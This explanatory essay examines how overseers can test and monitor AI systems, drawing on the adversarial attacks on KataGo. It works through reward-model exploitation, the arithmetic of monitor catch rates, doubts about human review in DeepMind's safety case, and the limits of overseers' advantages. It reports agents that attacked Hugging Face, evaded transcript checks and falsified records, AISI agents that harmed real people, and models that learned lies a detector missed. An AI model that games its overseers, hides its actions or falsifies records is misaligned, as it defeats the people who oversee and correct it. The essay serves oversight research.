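Held-out finds also become less useful as tests the more developers use them. If a developer tries 20 ineffective repairs, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the developer may well choose that one. A find is no longer held out once anyone trains on it. When Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, the attack became less useful for measuring how KataGo would cope with something new.

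The same reasoning applies to detectors. If training favours lies that a detector misses, then finding no lies with it afterwards is weak evidence of honesty. The developer could keep a second detector, built differently, only for testing. If the first detector stops finding lies while the second finds as many as before, training has probably removed only the signs that the first one could detect.

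A developer can keep a flaw out of training to use as a later test and still protect users, because a filter or a requirement for human approval can block the dangerous action without changing the model. But these held-out flaws include only those the overseer was able to notice. A new search by somebody else is a better test, if the developer has the resources for one.

### Stopping a system and warning others

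A developer can also act on a find without retraining anything. The simplest step is to pause the system. If q is the probability that the reported flaw is real, H the expected harm from carrying on with it and C the cost of the pause, then pausing is worthwhile when

q × H > C

If a real flaw would cause $10 million of harm when left running and a pause would cost $1 million, the developer should pause whenever the flaw is more than 10% likely to be real. The developer doesn't need to know what caused the flaw before pausing, and it can restart the system if the report turns out to be false. Copies of a model share the same neural network, so a serious flaw in one copy is a reason to pause or check the others.

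A flaw found in one system may also matter to people who run others. The cyclic attack worked against several Go programs, and flaws can pass from one generation of a model to the next. A May 2026 entry on FAR.AI's *News* page reports that a publicly available method of bypassing a DeepSeek model's safeguards worked unchanged on its successor. Evidently nobody had fixed the flaw, even though anyone could have known about it.

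Attackers also learn from public warnings. Kellin Pelrine learned to beat Go programs by studying records of the adversary's games. An overseer can reduce this risk by telling the affected developers and publishing the details only after they have had time to respond.

### One incident and 1,200 agents

Finding one flaw can also lead an investigator to many others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to work from, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

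OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many also tried to get around a check of their transcripts that OpenAI had never put in place, so the prospect of being caught led them to try to hide what they were doing rather than stop.

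Random review would have been a poor way to learn all this. If each of the 700 attackers had left one transcript, a reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts and recognised 5% of the bad ones in that sample would have had about a 30% chance of noticing even one attacker. But the investigators knew about the attack from the start, and the message board connected the agents involved.

Their evidence also had problems. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The three people had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

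OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after their first visit and supplied a fuller set of transcripts when they pointed out gaps. This further access helped the investigators, who learned on the last visit that a word they had taken for a phase of a joint project was an agent's name. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that nothing redacted was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

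The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either of these, or OpenAI's planned repairs. Finding out whether those repairs work would require a separate test, in situations that OpenAI had not used to design them.

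## When the stronger system attacks the overseer

The attack on KataGo looks like good news for overseers, because a weak player found a flaw in a much stronger one, but it is also a warning about AI overseers. KataGo can play Go better than any person and still had a blind spot, so a neural network that checks another system's work probably has blind spots too. Unlike KataGo, an AI overseer may also face an opponent stronger than itself.

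### Training against a helper

Adam Gleave and other researchers at FAR.AI developed this objection in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making AI safe use one AI system, the helper, to train or check another, the main system. A common helper is a reward model, a network that learns to predict how people would rate answers and then scores far more of them than people could read.

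Training changes the main system in whatever way raises its score. Usually that means giving better answers, but it can also mean giving bad answers that the helper overrates. A search for high scores can find these answers even when they are rare. Suppose the helper is right about 99.9% of possible answers, but the other 0.1% are bad answers that it scores higher than any good one. If the main system picks an answer at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking an overrated one. If it tries 100 random answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is about 10%, and with 5,000 answers it is over 99%.

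The FAR.AI researchers point out that the attacker may simply be the training process. The main system doesn't need to intend the attack or even know that the helper exists. For example, reward models have given high scores to gibberish, and one system trained on people's ratings learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

Training gives the main system most of the advantages that the Go adversary had. The helper stays the same between updates, the main system can try again as often as the developer's computing budget allows, every attempt gets a definite score, and a failed attempt harms nobody.

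The danger depends on how the developer uses the helper. The researchers roughly rate the risk as high when the helper's scores directly train the main system, as they do when the helper is a reward model or a debate judge. They rate it lower when the main system only learns to imitate examples, or when the helper only audits a finished model, because the main system then gets no direct reward for fooling the helper. But a developer is unlikely to scrap an expensive model over one failed audit. If it adjusts the training and repeats the audit until the model passes, the model gets several chances to fool the helper.

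In 2023 the researchers estimated a 20% chance of solving this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. A solution only had to ensure that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The probabilities were subjective guesses, but the later failure of three defences for KataGo fits the researchers' pessimism about the near term.

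### Is the problem only a need for more data?

One critic replied that exploitable helpers mostly make training less efficient. People regularly rate samples of the main system's latest answers. If the system has started to exploit the helper, people will see the exploit in those samples and mark it down, and the developer can retrain the helper on their ratings. The helper therefore only has to judge the kinds of answer the main system currently gives. A helper with more blind spots needs more human ratings, but larger models have tended to learn from fewer ratings. The critic also expected most exploits to be harmless failures that would appear early, when the developer would have a commercial reason to fix them.

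Defenders of the original argument accept much of this for ordinary training. They think that, at worst, the system would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which would waste money but probably not be dangerous. They are less confident about how many ratings the training would need. If people had to correct almost every exploit individually, the number could grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. They also worry that rewarding bad behaviour for a while could leave a tendency in the network that later corrections would teach it to hide instead of removing. The critic sees little reason to expect this, and the defenders are unsure.

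The disagreement depends on whether people can recognise an exploit when they see one. The critic assumes they can, which is a safe assumption for gibberish. The assumption fails when an overseer misses most faults, because the faulty answers it misses go back into training as good ones. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments later produced both honest and evasive models, depending partly on how many lies the detector caught. Buying more human ratings can fix a shortage, but it doesn't help if the raters are wrong in the same way each time.

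Another reply is that weak spots in the main system can help its overseers. A misaligned system that people can trick may struggle to keep secrets. If it had broken into a server, for instance, a tester might be able to talk it into admitting this. The FAR.AI researchers worry more about flaws in helpers, since a main system with good aims isn't necessarily dangerous just because people can trick it.

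So far, AI systems have had plenty of weak spots for overseers to use. In December 2025 the UK government reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Getting a model to break its rules is also different from getting it to reveal a hidden aim, and criminals can use the same weak spots as overseers. A sufficiently capable system might find and repair its own weak spots, so overseers may lose this advantage.

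### Who gets to try again

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models. In AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, oversight consists of auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The table compares auditing and monitoring with the attack on KataGo.

| | Go attack | Testing a model before release | Watching a model in use |
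|---|---|---|---|
| Who is frozen | KataGo, the stronger side | The model, during each round of tests | Often the overseer, between updates |
| Who may retry | The adversary, without limit | The overseer, until the release date | The model, until somebody stops it |
| Who sees the result | The adversary, from the score | The overseer, if it can recognise a flaw | Often the model, which can see whether its action worked |
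| Who adapts | The adversary | The overseer, by changing its tests | Both, but the model may adapt faster |
| What one loss costs the weaker side | Some computing time | Usually one wasted test | Possibly serious or permanent harm |

Before release, the overseer's position is much like the Go adversary's. The overseer can fail hundreds of times with little consequence, and it needs only one confirmed flaw to show that the model isn't ready.

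Once the model is in use, the roles are reversed. The model can now fail many times if nobody acts on its failures, and one success may be enough, while the overseer has to stop every attack. A low success rate is therefore worth much more to an overseer looking for a flaw before release than to one trying to block attacks afterwards.

Both oversight columns are simplified. In testing, the overseer gets no score showing whether it has found a real flaw, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the tests are over. In use, the model's network is usually frozen too, but the model can still learn from an error message within a single task or leave notes for other copies, whereas an overseer may keep the same instructions for weeks.

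Failed tests can also have consequences outside the test environment. AISI gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity evaluation, and in a few runs they went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access and began to monitor evaluations as they ran. An overseer can retry freely only if the test environment contains the model's mistakes, and containment becomes harder as models become more capable.

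### One success in 100 attempts

Suppose an overseer catches 99% of a system's attempts to do something forbidden, which is far better than the weak overseers described so far. The system makes 100 independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. The chance that the overseer catches all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the system succeeds about 63% of the time.

To reduce that to 5%, the overseer would have to catch 99.95% of attempts, missing about one in 2,000 instead of one in 100. It would then probably raise more false alarms.

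The 63% figure applies only if the system can keep trying after it is caught. If the developer shuts it down at the first catch, its chance of success is 1%, because its first attempt has to succeed. If the developer waits until the tenth catch, the chance is about 10%. A faster response can therefore reduce the risk more than a modest improvement in detection.

A quick response doesn't help if the attempts happen at once. If 100 copies of a model each make one attempt before anyone can react, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%.

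The 99% is also an average, and a system that already knew which methods the overseer always misses would succeed on its first attempt.

Adding a second overseer can help a lot. If it also catches 99% of attempts, and its misses are unrelated to the first one's, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both, and the system's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts falls to 1%. If the second overseer misses half of what the first one misses, that chance is still 39%. The FAR.AI researchers recommend using several helpers of different kinds for this reason, but they warn that attacks often transfer between systems, as the cyclic attack did.

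### Doubts about human reviewers

If AI overseers have blind spots, a developer might rely on people as the final safeguard. Google DeepMind did so in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation.

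DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to succeed. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that DeepMind had asserted this premise without demonstrating it. The safety case didn't specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly.

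The reviewers also gave examples of ordinary controls failing when nobody was trying to hide anything. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These cases show that a single bad change can get through a company's checks and do enormous damage before anyone can stop it, but since both were accidents, they don't show that a saboteur could have planned the same result.

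AI systems may also be harder to oversee than employees. They work faster and can produce more than people have time to review. Copies of a model may all make the same mistake at once. Reviewers tire of alerts or come to trust a system that is usually right, and companies have a financial incentive to check less. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

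Barrett and colleagues also warn that if AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logging software that will later check AI systems, a system could attack the overseer's tools. This problem did not arise in Go, because KataGo's adversary had no way to alter the scoring program.

The review shows that the safety case hadn't established its conclusion, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous. The six reviewers looked for ways the argument could fail, and they had little contact with DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. But their doubts about human oversight don't depend on the details of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of those doubts become more serious as models improve.

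### What the overseer has in its favour

An overseer employed by the system's developer can do much more than the Go adversary could.

The overseer can examine the system's internals. A system has no direct control over its own weights, so internal evidence may be harder for it to fake than a written explanation. But in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, some models learned to write lies that a detector missed, even though the detector read the internal activity of the original model, which the model being trained could not change.

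The overseer can also keep records. An AI system that deceives today's reviewer then also has to deceive anyone who reads them later, perhaps with better tools, whereas a Go program that wins by a trick keeps its win. Records are most useful against harm that builds up slowly or can be reversed. They are less useful if the damage is immediate or if the system can falsify them, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

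Extra time can help a weaker player, and Shin Jin-seo had far more time than KataGo in their match. An overseer can spend a week studying an action that the system proposed in a second, if the action can wait. Delaying most actions that long would make the system useless, so the overseer has to save the extra time for the few that matter most.

The overseer can run copies of the system through the same situation many times. If a model has a 1% chance of misbehaving there, a single run will probably reveal nothing, but 300 reruns have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, provided the overseer can recognise it. This doesn't work if the model can tell the reruns from the original.

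The FAR.AI researchers also suggest regularly returning the model to an earlier version during training, then retraining it with the latest overseer. This would remove anything the model had learned by exploiting the old overseer, and the new one would only have to avoid falling for the same trick again. However, the developer would have to repeat training each time.

Finally, the overseer chooses the tests. It can put the system in situations that would rarely arise in ordinary use, but it has to know what to look for. DeepMind ran 11 tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro understood its situation well enough to act on it. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of them essentially tested whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so they counted only about three distinct tests.

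Even a wide choice of tests can't support very strong claims by itself. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically have to keep their failure probability to around one in a billion. By the rule of three over n, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 billion independent tests without a failure.

### How large a head start?

These advantages resemble a handicap in Go, which makes up for only a certain difference in strength. Suppose an overseer's advantages are worth 400 rating points. Against a system 800 points stronger, they raise the overseer's chance of winning from about 1% to 9%. If the next system is another 400 points stronger, the chance falls back to about 1% unless the overseer's advantages have grown too.

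There is no reliable estimate of what these advantages are worth in practice, and they may be shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

The overseer's advantages are probably most useful before release, when it can combine them. It can rerun the same test on many copies of the system, examine the system's internals each time and take days to study the results. After release, the overseer may have only a record of what the system did and a few seconds to decide whether to allow the next action.

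A head start also gives little protection against a blind spot. Kellin Pelrine exploited one to beat a Go program that started nine stones ahead. An overseer with complete records and full access to a system's internals could lose in the same way if the overseer always misjudges one kind of action and the system has learned which kind.
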